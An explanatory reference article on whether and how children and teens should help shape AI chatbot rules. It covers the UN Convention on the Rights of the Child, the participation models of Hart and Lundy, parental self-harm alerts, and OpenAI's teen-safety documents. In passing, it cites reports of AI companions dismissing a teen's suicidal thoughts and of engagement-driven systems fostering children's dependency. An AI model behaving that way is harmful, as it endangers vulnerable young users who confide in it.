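# Involving Children and Adolescents in Setting the Rules for the AI They Use

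## What the rules are, and what it means to involve children in them

Companies that offer AI chatbots, and the governments that regulate them, set rules for how these systems treat people under 18. They cover, for instance, which subjects a chatbot should avoid with a 14-year-old and what it should do when that user seems to be in danger. Minors rarely help write these rules. According to UNICEF's project page *AI for children*, they "remain largely excluded from shaping the very systems that affect them". Child participation means any arrangement that brings children's views into a decision, from a questionnaire to a shared vote. Its legal basis is the right to be heard in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which counts anyone under 18 as a child. Most company rules for minors cover only those aged 13 to 17.

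UNICEF's *Children are adopting AI technologies more than three times faster than adults* (2026) estimates that at least 20 million children use AI in ten countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia. About 13 million of them use it for learning and homework, and more than 2 million, or one in ten, ask it for advice on things that worry them. UNICEF and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed roughly 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, plus as many parents, and scaled the answers up with population data. The ten countries do not include the United States or any member of the European Union, and the survey left out children under 12. Some of those younger children also use chatbots, and a rulebook for users aged 13 to 17 does not address them. UNICEF reports that in Argentina more than a third of 9- to 11-year-olds go to ChatGPT for information.

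### The layers of a rule

What a chatbot does with a minor's message depends on several layers, and different people control each one.

| Layer | What it settles | Where an outsider's view can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Law | What operators must do | Hearings, public consultations, contact with legislators |
| Company policy | Who may have an account, and which features exist | Advisory councils, meetings with staff |
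| Written behaviour rules | What the model should say or refuse | Comments on drafts |
| Training | How far the model actually behaves that way | Ratings of sample answers |
| Filters | Which messages software blocks or flags | Definitions of harm, test cases |
| Age detection | Whom the system treats as a minor | Reports of wrong guesses |
| Parental controls | What a parent can switch off or learn | User research, and each family's own choice of settings |

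Outsiders already work at some of these points. In December 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added Under-18 Principles for teens to the Model Spec, its public document of behaviour rules. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). At the filter layer, OpenAI publishes teen safety policies that other developers can build into their own products, and it names Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, two outside organisations, when presenting them.

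Training is harder to inspect. In one common method, people look at pairs of outputs and mark the better one, and engineers adjust the model until it tends to produce the preferred kind. The people who mark the pairs shape the model's behaviour without writing any rules. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, used this method with community groups in Montréal. The project dealt with images of public spaces and did not concern minors, but the same mechanics apply. Thirty organisations helped to define six criteria for a good public space and to build a set of 37,710 comparisons between images, which Mushkani used to retrain an image generator. Residents then compared the new version with the old. They preferred the new one in 700 judgments, the old one in 300, and neither in the other 1,100. Lay judgments can therefore change a model, though in this case residents had no preference more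 than half the time.

### One rule, followed through the layers

Should a chatbot alert a parent when a teen mentions self-harm? The answer a family gets comes from nearly every layer in the table.

American state law has mostly dealt with a related duty, to help the user directly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with new laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 (its list names eleven), all of which require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California already had such a duty, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* analysis. The June 2026 version of SB 1119, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119* summary, would have gone further by requiring operators to notify a parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm and was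 connected to the parent's. SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026), but its final text may differ from the June version.

Companies had started building alerts before that. OpenAI announced that parents would receive a notification when its system detected a teen "in a moment of acute distress", and promised in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that expert input would guide the feature. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains how it works now:

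1. A parent and a teen link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. Alerts are on by default from then on.
2. Software picks out prompts that indicate a serious self-harm concern.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress.
4. If the reviewers find them, the parent gets a text message, email or push notification, with links to support resources. The parent cannot read the conversation.

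The teen can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent then learns of it.

The behaviour rules govern what ChatGPT writes back to the teen in the meantime. Under the Under-18 Principles, it should encourage the teen to seek trusted offline support and, if the risk is imminent, to contact emergency services or a crisis line. When OpenAI's age-prediction model is unsure about a user, OpenAI applies the under-18 experience by default, which can bring a teen who gave a false age under the stricter content rules. But these parental alerts go only to a linked parent, so if no parent is linked, no alert is sent even when the model guesses the teen's age correctly.

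Meta introduced a similar feature in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. The company built a dedicated AI system to identify high-risk conversations, according to Good Morning America's *Meta says it will alert parents*, and consulted parents first. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports that the company is also using feedback from more than 75 clinicians to improve what its assistant, Meta AI, says to teens about suicide and self-harm. The online-safety organisation ConnectSafely raised teens' right to privacy in its coverage of the launch, *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026). By late October the alerts covered Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI, according to Scripps News' *Meta now alerts parents when teens search for self-harm content* (2026).

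A teenager could reasonably have an opinion on almost every step of this, and each opinion concerns a different layer of the rules. Legislators and senior managers decide whether alerts should exist at all. The filter and the reviewers' instructions determine how serious a message has to be before anyone acts on it. A teen who thinks the chatbot should give a warning before a parent hears anything is asking for a change to the behaviour rules, and probably to the product as well. A teen whose linked parent is the source of the trouble has a complaint about the design of the parental controls, which allow each teen only one linked parent or guardian at a time. A company can therefore consult minors carefully about one layer while the decision they care about is made at another.

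### Two ways of describing participation

People who study child participation mostly use two schemes. The older is the eight-rung ladder in Hart's *Children's Participation* (1992), an essay for UNICEF. Hart borrowed the image of a ladder from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article on adult participation, but the examples are his own.

1. Manipulation: pre-school children carry political placards that they do not understand.
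2. Decoration: children wear a campaign's T-shirts and sing at its event, and nobody pretends that the cause came from them.
3. Tokenism: adults choose articulate, charming children for a conference panel, with little preparation and no contact with the peers they supposedly represent.
4. Assigned but informed: at the World Summit for Children, young pages ushered 71 world leaders around the UN building, in a role that they understood.
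5. Consulted and informed: the television company Nickelodeon showed cheap trial versions of programmes to a panel of children, redesigned them, and went back to the same panel.
6. Adult-initiated, shared decisions with children: children, teenagers and parents in East Harlem, New York, built models for a new park, and landscape designers worked from the models.
7. Child-initiated and directed: children under eight built a system of dams on a sandbank behind their school in Vermont.
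8. Child-initiated, shared decisions with adults: New York high-school students campaigned for better sex education, worked with Planned Parenthood on a proposal, and got peer counsellors into schools.

Hart counts the first three rungs of the ladder as non-participation. Organisations have since used the ladder to evaluate their own work, but Hart (2008) writes in *Stepping Back from 'The Ladder'* that it was never meant as a comprehensive evaluation tool. Hart adds that adults need not always push children towards the top, as long as children know they have the option. Hart also concedes that the ladder is culturally biased. In Sri Lankan villages, Hart had met children who took evident pride in building and maintaining wells but did not seem to have initiated any of the projects. The ladder is poorly suited to such cases because it ranks participation higher when children show individual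 initiative.

The other scheme comes from Laura Lundy, a professor of children's rights at Queen's University Belfast. Lundy's article *'Voice' is not enough* (2007), which grew out of research on schools in Northern Ireland, criticizes the phrase "pupil voice". Lundy thinks the phrase reduces the legal duty to letting children speak, when the Convention also requires adults to give children's views due weight. Lundy therefore names four conditions, which Times Higher Education's *The Lundy Model* defines. Space means that children have an opportunity to express a view, and voice means that they get help in expressing it. Audience means that someone listens, and influence means that adults act on the view "as appropriate". The order is chronological, as the European Commission's *The Lundy model of child participation* (2022) points out, so a process can stall at any point. Lundy thinks feedback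 is often weak, and Child Friendly Governance's *Laura Lundy on child participation with a purpose* advises adults to promise it at the outset and to explain why they turned a proposal down.

The same exercise, such as a survey, can be assessed differently under the two schemes. Hart assigns about rung five to a questionnaire that the city of Toronto sent to young people, and adds that the city should have promised to share the findings with them. A survey with no feedback would rate much lower, because Hart's examples of manipulation include children whom adults consult and then tell nothing. In Lundy's terms, a survey offers space but only limited voice, since adults choose the questions. Whether it also offers an audience depends on who reads the results.

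A youth council, a standing group of minors that advises a company or public body, can range from rung three to rung six of Hart's ladder. If adults pick the members for their polish and set every agenda, it resembles Hart's conference panel. It reaches rung five if the members see how the organisation used their advice, while rung six requires that they share in the decision itself. A council's main advantage falls under Lundy's third heading, because it meets repeatedly and so can have a regular audience, provided that the adults in the room have the power to act.

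A co-design workshop, in which children help to produce a design, does best when judged by Hart's ladder. The East Harlem park is the model case at rung six. Its designers combined the groups' ideas into alternative plans, and residents criticised these before the final plan was fixed. Those designers were going to build a park, but many workshops about AI could share every decision about a paper prototype without anyone present who controls a product. Such a workshop would rank high on Hart's ladder but fail Lundy's test at audience. Lundy's test is more useful for judging rules that a handful of companies and legislatures write.

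### Four levels of influence

Neither scheme includes a way for an outsider to tell whether a rule changed. *The Impact of Young People's Participation on Local Government Decision-Making in England* notes a similar gap in research on participation, where scholars have given much attention to helping children express themselves and far less to whether this affects what institutions decide. This reference therefore uses its own scale, which is not an established instrument and does not come from Hart or Lundy.

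1. A body asked minors for their views.
2. The body says that it listened.
3. A traceable change exists, meaning that a record links something minors said to a change in a product or rule.
4. Evidence shows that the change helped.

A company that surveys teens about parent alerts reaches level one. If it then announces that young people's feedback "informed" the feature, it reaches level two, though only by its own account. Level three would require something like a published summary in which teens ask for a warning before the alert goes out, after which the company releases a version with the warning and cites the request. Level four would require someone to compare outcomes, such as whether teens with the warning unlink their accounts less often or get help sooner.

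The scale measures how much influence children have, not how respectfully they are treated. The *National Framework for Children and Young People's Participation in Decision-making* (2024), from Ireland's Department of Children, Equality, Disability, Integration and Youth, builds on Lundy's model. It states that giving due weight to children's views does not always mean doing what they want, and that adults should explain what is possible and why they decided as they did. A company that has a sound safety reason to refuse a request from teens, and tells them the reason, stays at level two. It has still treated them better than a company that reaches level three by adopting a popular suggestion for publicity. A low grade can also reflect incomplete records, since a change may have happened and done some good without anyone documenting or measuring it.

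## The case for giving children a say, and the objections

The legal argument for involving children in rules about AI rests mainly on Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). The article gives every child who can form a view the right to express it freely on all matters affecting the child, and requires governments to give that view "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". Its second paragraph covers court cases and administrative proceedings, such as custody disputes and school exclusions. A chatbot's instructions are neither, so the argument for hearing children about them depends on the first paragraph's general wording and on how the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors compliance with the treaty, interprets it. The committee's general comments are authoritative interpretations, but they do not bind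 governments as the treaty does.

### What governments owe

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 12, The right of the child to be heard* (2009) goes through Article 12 phrase by phrase. The committee reads "shall assure" as leaving governments no discretion, so they need some mechanism for collecting children's views and have to take those views seriously. Governments must presume that a child can form a view, and the committee discourages minimum ages. A child needs only enough understanding of a subject to form an opinion about it, not comprehensive knowledge. The right also belongs to groups, including all the children of a country, and the committee wants governments to consider children's views when they prepare laws.

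Whether AI rules count as a matter "affecting the child" depends on how broadly one reads the phrase. The Convention's drafters considered and rejected a list of such matters, but they added the phrase to make clear that children were not getting a general political mandate. The committee favours a broad reading and asks governments to listen wherever children's perspective can improve a solution. On that reading, a law about what a chatbot may say to a 14-year-old clearly counts, while a law on the export of computer chips probably does not.

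"Due weight" is harder to define. The committee rejects age as the only measure, because information, experience and support also affect what a child understands. It defines maturity as the capacity to express views "in a reasonable and independent manner", and adds that assessing this capacity properly matters more when the outcome affects the child's life more. When a child has this capacity, their view must be "a significant factor" in the decision. The committee does not give children a veto, and it concedes that adults will find age and maturity harder to assess when children speak as a group. It is much firmer on feedback, requiring the decision-maker to tell children the outcome and explain how their views counted. This requirement is also easier to check, because outsiders can see whether an explanation exists but not how much weight a legislator privately gave to an opinion.

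Three other articles are relevant. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in the actions of legislatures, courts, administrative authorities and welfare institutions. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' right to guide a child in line with the child's evolving capacities, so parents should guide less as the child learns to manage alone. Article 16 protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, family, home and correspondence. In General Comment No. 12, the committee sees no tension between Articles 3 and 12, because hearing the child (Article 12) is the method for achieving the child's best interests (Article 3). This argument is persuasive when adults do not know what would help, but less so when they have already asked the child and what the child wants looks dangerous.

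The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies these principles to digital technology, explicitly including AI. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries for the comment. It tells governments to involve children when they draft digital laws and policies, including children who lack devices or the skills to use them. It also warns that consultation must not lead to undue monitoring of children or needless collection of their data.

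### What the texts ask of companies

The Convention binds states. Article 3 mentions private bodies, but only welfare institutions, which doesn't cover technology companies. General Comment No. 25 addresses companies indirectly, by asking states to ensure that digital service providers "actively engage with children" and give their views "due consideration" when developing products. This is softer than the Convention's "shall assure" and "due weight". The committee also wants states to require businesses to assess how their products affect children's rights and to publish the results. It holds that businesses should respect children's rights in any case, but a company has an enforceable duty to listen to children only if a government makes it law.

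The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but is the only UN member state that has not ratified it. American legislators who write rules on chatbots therefore have no duty under Article 12 to hear children, and the country has no treaty duty to make OpenAI and Meta, which are based there, listen to them. Countries that ratified the Convention have duties towards children who use American products on their territory. General Comment No. 25 also recommends that they consider measures on what businesses do abroad, if there is a reasonable link between the state and the conduct. The legal argument is therefore strongest against regulators in countries that ratified, such as Brazil, and weakest against the Californian companies that write many of the rules.

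UN agencies have tried to extend the principle through non-binding documents. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which the UN telecommunications agency issued that November with UNICEF, UNESCO, the committee and others, calls for a varied group of children to take part, safely and in a way that matters, in every stage of AI policy and in designing, developing, deploying and reviewing AI models. Read literally, that covers how engineers train a model as well as the written rules. But the sentence does not specify who should arrange this participation, although the signatories address many of their other recommendations to states or businesses. They ask companies for regular audits, assessments of the effects on children's rights, and ways for children to report problems, but that passage does not ask companies to include children in the audits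 or assessments.

Version 3.0 of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children*, published in December 2025, makes non-binding recommendations to governments and businesses. The eighth of its ten requirements is to "ensure inclusion of and for children". UNICEF prepared this version using an expert advisory group, an expert consultation, peer review and a twelve-country study with children and caregivers, so children contributed mainly as research participants. For the first draft, in 2020, UNICEF had also invited comments from "adult and child citizens".

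Organisations that favour participation can still turn to experts first. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* (2026) asks for children from varied linguistic, cultural and economic backgrounds to take part in design and testing. It then lists four things an organisation can do within a quarter, which include inviting a child development expert to a product review but not inviting a child.

### Three arguments that do not need a treaty

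Since the treaty does not reach the companies directly, much depends on whether there are moral or practical reasons to involve children anyway. One argument concerns knowledge:

1. People write better rules for a product if they know how its users behave and what those users fear.
2. Teens know things about their own use of chatbots that the adults in charge do not.
3. Adults can learn some of these things only by asking.
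4. *Conclusion:* the people who write the rules should ask teens before they settle them.

Some evidence supports the second premise. In the ten-country survey behind UNICEF Innocenti (2026), a brief from UNICEF's research office, up to half of the children had used AI, while at least three in four parents had never done so. The survey question named ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and a few other generative products. But this evidence is only about parents. OpenAI's staff know chatbots very well and can study records of conversations in bulk, so for them the argument depends on the third premise. Those records can't show what a teen decided not to type after a friend's mother received an alert, and only the teen can report that. The argument is good, but it supports careful interviews at least as much as a youth council, and it gives no reason to let teens decide anything.

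A second argument is about fairness:

1. Whoever makes rules for other people owes them some part in the process, usually through a vote.
2. Minors have to live with rules about AI, and they have no vote.
3. A hearing, followed by reasons, is the least that can make up for the missing vote.
4. *Conclusion:* those who make rules about AI for minors owe minors a hearing.

This argument seems right for legislation but is weaker for company rules, because adults do not vote on the Model Spec either, and a teen who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it. However, companies apply stricter rules to minors because of their age and offer parents controls over their accounts, neither of which adult customers face. One objection is that parents already speak for their children as voters and customers. But General Comment No. 12 warns that in many legal cases a parent who represents a child may have a conflict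 of interest with that child. A rule about what parents get to know could easily create such a conflict. Unlike the argument from knowledge, the argument from fairness holds even if teens have nothing useful to add.

The last argument appeals to development:

1. Young people learn to judge well partly by making judgements that matter.
2. Working out how a chatbot should behave exercises their judgement about a technology they will use as adults.
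3. Adults have a duty to help children develop.
4. *Conclusion:* adults should include children in this work.

The committee accepts something close to this when it calls child participation "a tool to stimulate the full development of the personality". This is the weakest of the three reasons for companies to change how they write rules, because a classroom debate could do the same good without influencing a product. The debate would also reach thirty pupils, while a company's council might have a dozen members. The argument does count against sham exercises. General Comment No. 12 notes that children at school can observe whether adults really give their views weight. If they find that adults do not, they will probably conclude that speaking up is pointless.

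### Objections and replies

Children's competence to advise on AI rules varies with the question. A 13-year-old is unlikely to know what a false-positive rate is, and may misjudge what would help in a crisis, but can say whether a warning is readable or whether classmates would stop confiding in a chatbot that might tell their parents. Clinicians know more about which messages signal danger. General Comment No. 12 lets maturity affect how much a child's view counts, but not the right to express it. It also requires adults to explain the options and their consequences beforehand, so some apparent incompetence is the organiser's failure to prepare participants. The objection that children lack competence still has some force on self-harm, where mistakes can be fatal and the committee's own standard calls for the most careful assessment of maturity. A company with millions of users cannot assess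 each of them, but it can separate its questions by age and subject, and state which answers it treated as information and which as preferences.

Teens may also ask for rules that endanger them, such as one that no parent should ever hear about a suicidal message. The product itself may even have shaped their wishes. 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), a statement signed by Amnesty International and more than thirty other organisations, warns that AI systems designed to maximise engagement can exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities and encourage dependency. If that is right, a teen's request for a more devoted AI companion is poor evidence of what is good for the teen. The usual reply, which Ireland's participation framework also gives, is that adults must give children's views due weight but need not obey them,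 and that Article 3 still applies. That reply works, but it means that children's views will rarely change the outcome on the questions where adults feel surest about safety. Their views can still change the details. If many teens say they would hide their distress from a chatbot that reports it, adults need to know this about how the rule would work, even if they reject the teens' preferred solution.

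Another worry is that asking children shifts responsibility away from companies. A company whose product hurts someone could point out that teens helped design it. The signatories of the 5Rights Foundation statement insist that the companies that build, deploy and profit from AI should be responsible for it, and must prove a system safe before they sell it. The same statement also asks governments to support children's participation in the governance, design and development of AI. The two demands are compatible if children advise and the company answers for the result, so a teen's approval can never count as evidence of safety. Participation can also burden the children themselves. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), treat much of what people contribute to machine learning as work, and warn that it can be exploitative. General Comment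 No. 12 makes participation voluntary, lets children stop at any stage, and cautions that a hearing can itself be traumatic, which is a serious concern for anyone who plans to ask teens about suicide.

Another objection is that a handful of confident teenagers cannot speak for all the others. General Comment No. 12 notes that youth parliaments and municipal children's councils involve relatively few children and should be "just one of many approaches". Organisers who want to know what most teens prefer need a survey, since a dozen volunteers are close to useless for that. But one person may be enough to reveal a flaw. If a teen's linked parent is abusive, for example, nobody needs to establish how typical that teen is before fixing the design. Such a teen seems unlikely to apply for a company's council, and even less likely to raise the subject there, so a company that wants to hear about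 cases like this would do better to go through helplines or youth services, with proper safeguards.

Participation can also lend legitimacy to decisions that adults have already made, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". Lundy meant her four conditions for participation as a remedy for empty consultation, but in *In defence of tokenism?* (2018) she argues that fear of tokenism should not become a reason to leave children out, because a flawed exercise can still be a start. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on who controls what is made public about the exercise. A school council that achieves nothing in its first year can complain publicly in its second, but advisers who have signed a company's confidentiality agreements may be unable to, while the company can go on using their names. General Comment No. 12 offers some protection. Adults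 must tell children in advance how much their views could change and afterwards how they interpreted and used those views, and should let children challenge the analysis where necessary. An honest organiser would therefore have to admit at the outset if the decision was already final, and the exercise would lose most of its publicity value.

### The parental alert under the Convention

OpenAI's alerts, which go to a linked parent when reviewers think a teen is in acute distress, put several of these articles in conflict. The case for the alerts begins with protection. Article 3 of the Convention obliges states to ensure the care a child needs, taking account of the rights and duties of parents. A parent can do things that software cannot, such as sit with the child or lock away the medicines. It is also unsafe to leave the matter to chatbots in general. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest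 bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) mentions reports of AI companions that dismissed a teen's suicidal thoughts.

The alert does less well on privacy. General Comment No. 25 says that any interference with a child's privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate purpose, use as little data as possible, be proportionate and be in the child's best interests. Preventing suicide is a legitimate purpose, and OpenAI limits the use of data in one important respect, since the parent cannot read the conversation. Proportionality depends on how serious a message must be to trigger an alert and how often alerts are mistaken. The scanning that precedes the alert raises a further problem. The committee says that digital surveillance of children should not be routine or indiscriminate, and that children should have a right to object to it in commercial settings. Software that routinely checks a teen's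 messages for signs of self-harm is hard to reconcile with the first of these conditions. A teen can object by unlinking the accounts, but the parent then finds out, which may deter some teens.

The committee is also uneasy about parental monitoring. The same comment notes that safety technology, if adults apply it carelessly, may keep a child from reaching a helpline or looking up sensitive information, and that privacy may be vital where a parent is the threat. The committee wants online counselling services to be exempt from any parental consent requirement. General Comment No. 12 says children of any age should be able to get confidential medical counselling without a parent's consent where their safety or well-being requires it.

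A conversation with ChatGPT arguably does not deserve the same confidentiality as counselling. In General Comment No. 25, the committee expects professionals or people with appropriate training to provide confidential health services under regulated oversight, and a general-purpose chatbot does not meet that description. But a teen who tells a chatbot about a suicidal thought may be looking for what confidential counselling is supposed to provide. If the chatbot cannot promise confidentiality, it should at least tell the teen so and direct them to a service that can.

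Teens have a right to be heard as a group when someone writes the alert rule, and individually before someone acts on it. The second is difficult to honour because a proper hearing would mean asking the teen what is wrong and whom it would be safe to tell, and a person in danger may not have time for that. A warning would be quicker, but it could lead the teen to deny everything or close the app. Article 12 therefore conflicts with Article 3 when the teen may need help quickly, and again if the teen refuses consent.

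The presumption of capacity still holds at 13, so adults should want to know what the teen thinks. Giving that view due weight requires, at a minimum, that somebody ask for the reason behind it. Suppose a 13-year-old does not want a parent to be alerted. If the reason is embarrassment, the people in charge can adjust the wording of the message, or give the teen a chance to speak to the parent first, and still send the alert. If the reason is that the parent is violent, the teen's maturity hardly matters, because the teen is reporting a fact that the company does not have, and someone should find another adult or a child protection service.

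The role of parents has changed by the time a child is 17. According to General Comment No. 12, parental direction should turn into reminders and advice as a child gains experience, and eventually into "an exchange on an equal footing". If a 17-year-old has thought about it and would rather deal with a doctor or a helpline than a parent, that preference should normally prevail unless there is an immediate danger to life. But acute distress can impair a person's judgement at 17 as much as at 13. To address this, a company could let 17-year-olds choose, before any crisis, which adult should receive an alert, and follow that choice in an emergency. The Convention does not prescribe such a setting, but the setting would respect Articles 5, 12 and 16 better than an automatic message to whichever parent had linked the account, and an adult would still be alerted.

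Any such scheme needs an age at which the default changes. The committee generally prefers to assess each child individually, but it accepts fixed ages in medicine. General Comment No. 12 welcomes laws that transfer the right to consent to treatment at a set age, provided that younger children who can show an informed view still have it taken into account. An alert system could likewise have one default for younger teens, another for older ones, and a way for a 14-year-old to argue for the older setting. Countries set very different ages. A Vietnamese decree that took effect in May 2026 requires both the child's and the parents' consent before anyone discloses the personal information of a child aged seven or over, according to Digital Watch's *UNICEF warns of AI risks to child online safety*.

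The difference between 13 and 17 also affects how a company should consult teens about the rule. Suppose most 13-year-olds accept an automatic alert and most 17-year-olds reject it. An average across all teens would look like mild disagreement and hide a good argument for two settings. If the company kept a single setting, it would need, under the standard in Article 12, to explain the decision to the 17-year-olds, whose view it had rejected.

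## How AI companies wrote their rules for under-18s

Between October 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI published a series of documents about how ChatGPT should treat teens, and most of them credit outside advisers. These documents are the best public evidence of whom the company consulted, although OpenAI wrote them and had an interest in how they were received. When it released its Teen Safety Blueprint in November 2025, more states were considering AI safety laws, senators had proposed banning chatbots for minors, and the company faced litigation involving a teen who had died by suicide. OpenAI was trying to get ahead of criticism, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025).

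A company under that kind of pressure gains more from naming a professional association that reviewed its rules than from naming a few 15-year-olds its researchers interviewed. Software companies also often study their users without publishing anything about it. So OpenAI may have asked teens even when a document doesn't mention them, but outsiders can't check what the teens said or whether it made a difference.

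### OpenAI's documents in order

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council had eight members at launch, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI's page later listed six, all adult professionals and most of them academics who study psychology or technology. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it had included several people who know how to build technology for healthy youth development because teens use ChatGPT differently from adults. The council advises OpenAI on matters such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations, but OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions.

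Some of these experts had already influenced a product. While OpenAI was developing parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to notify a parent whose teen seemed to be in distress. OpenAI reports that their feedback shaped the tone of the notifications, so that they would feel caring and respectful to teens and their families. The account is fairly specific about the advice and its effect, so if teens had given the advice, it would count as a traceable change, the third of the four levels of influence. Teens would also have been well qualified to give it, since they know best whether a message about them feels respectful.

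The Teen Safety Blueprint followed on 6 November. OpenAI presented it as a roadmap for its own products and a starting point for policymakers. In *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep improving "as we learn alongside parents, experts, and teens", but did not explain how teens would take part.

On 18 December OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec. OpenAI bases them on four commitments:

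1. Put teen safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals.
2. Promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources.
3. Treat teens like teens, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.
4. Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The model should take extra care when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm, eating disorders and body image, dangerous activities or substances, graphic or explicit material, or romantic and sexual roleplay, and when a teen wants to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The commitment to put safety first settles many conflicts in advance. For example, if a 16-year-old wants frank information about a drug that friends are taking, and a frank answer looks risky, the model should give a safer one. The commitment to treat teens like teens leaves many more questions undecided, such as what counts as talking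 down to them. Psychologists can advise on what 16-year-olds understand, but 16-year-olds are probably better judges of whether an answer is condescending.

OpenAI "previewed" the principles with external experts, including the American Psychological Association (APA), which suggests that its staff wrote the text and outsiders then commented on it. OpenAI credits the APA with "important insights for the long term" but does not list any resulting changes, so readers cannot trace the APA's influence. The announcement describes no role for teens in the drafting. OpenAI plans to refine the principles using new research, expert input and real-world use. Real-world use includes teens' use of ChatGPT, but this does not give them a chance to comment on the rules.

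In the announcement, Arthur C. Evans Jr., the APA's chief executive, also encourages developers to be more protective of younger users, but OpenAI describes a single set of principles for everyone from 13 to 17. Teens might well have raised the differences between ages too, since many 17-year-olds would presumably object to rules that suit a 13-year-old.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a similar blueprint for Japan. The same month, the company wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wanted AI that more people could "help shape". OpenAI staff presented their teen protections to representatives of European online-safety centres that spring. According to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI*, somebody asked whether model training was off by default. OpenAI answered that it was on, because the company wanted to improve the model for everyone,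 but that it could be turned off. Teens have an interest in whether a company trains its models on their conversations, but nobody at the meeting seems to have mentioned what teens thought of this default.

The European blueprint came out in May. In OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), the company proposes a minimum policy for users under 18. AI systems should:

- not encourage suicide or self-harm;
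- prohibit graphic or immersive sexual and violent content;
- not help minors with dangerous stunts or illegal substances;
- not reinforce harmful body ideals, for instance by rating a teen's appearance;
- not encourage teens to isolate themselves or keep secrets from trusted adults.

OpenAI also wants European law to require companies to notify a linked parent by default when a teen expresses suicidal intent. Under its neighbouring proposal, parents would learn about changed safety settings "where appropriate and consistent with the child's age and rights". The proposal on suicidal intent has no such qualification, so unless someone changed the default setting, a company would treat a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old alike.

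At the end of the European blueprint, OpenAI promises to "seek ongoing feedback from teens, parents, educators, and experts". It names its expert council there, but no group of teens. OpenAI does not propose making such feedback a legal requirement, so a company could follow every recommendation in the blueprint without consulting a minor. A company could also follow the nine principles in OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, published before the G7 summit in June, without talking to young people. The principles include independent audits and yearly risk assessments, which should consider children's developmental stage, evidence from actual use and relevant research.

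ChatGPT for Teens, launched on 18 August 2026, is a mode of ChatGPT that turns on automatically when users give an age between 13 and 17 or when software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a Study Mode that responds to schoolwork with guiding questions, and a reminder that steers teens towards it when they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. Teens or parents can set Study Hours, during which Study Mode is on by default. Parents with linked accounts can now get alerts related to eating disorders as well as self-harm. OpenAI also updated the Under-18 Principles. Besides avoiding romantic roleplay, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teens, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

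In its August announcement, OpenAI presents teens as successful users. Three in Virginia built a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to locate people under rubble, and Crystal Yang in Texas used ChatGPT to develop audio games for blind students. OpenAI does not report that any of them advised it on the product.

### Whom OpenAI credits

| Date | Document | Advisers credited | What it contains about teens' involvement |
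|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Expert council announcement | Council members and a network of physicians | Nothing |
| November 2025 | Teen Safety Blueprint announcement | Parents and experts, none by name | A promise to learn "alongside" teens |
| December 2025 | Under-18 Principles announcement | The APA, the expert council, physicians; ConnectSafely for a family guide | No role in drafting |
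| May 2026 | European blueprint | The expert council | A promise to seek teens' feedback |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens announcement | Teachers, scientists and teaching experts for Study Mode; unnamed experts for the principles | Examples of teens using ChatGPT |

OpenAI went further in some of its other publications. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) says that the company works closely with teens and collaborates with students. It names many adult organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the Family Online Safety Institute and Moonshot. Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence, advised on notifying parents when OpenAI deactivates a linked teen's account over violent threats. OpenAI does not name any youth group or give an example of a teen's suggestion. This is level two on the four-level scale, because OpenAI says it listens to teens but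 doesn't link anything they said to a change.

The clearest evidence that young people were involved comes from OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (6 August 2026). It reported that "youth representatives" had joined clinicians, researchers and educators at a meeting OpenAI held with the APA earlier that year. They discussed where young people lack support and how AI might help them find it. "Youth representatives" could mean teenagers or adults who speak for youth organisations. OpenAI also announced that it would work with the APA to convene teens and families, because such work should not be "based on assumptions". That was an equally good reason to ask teens about the Under-18 Principles eight months earlier.

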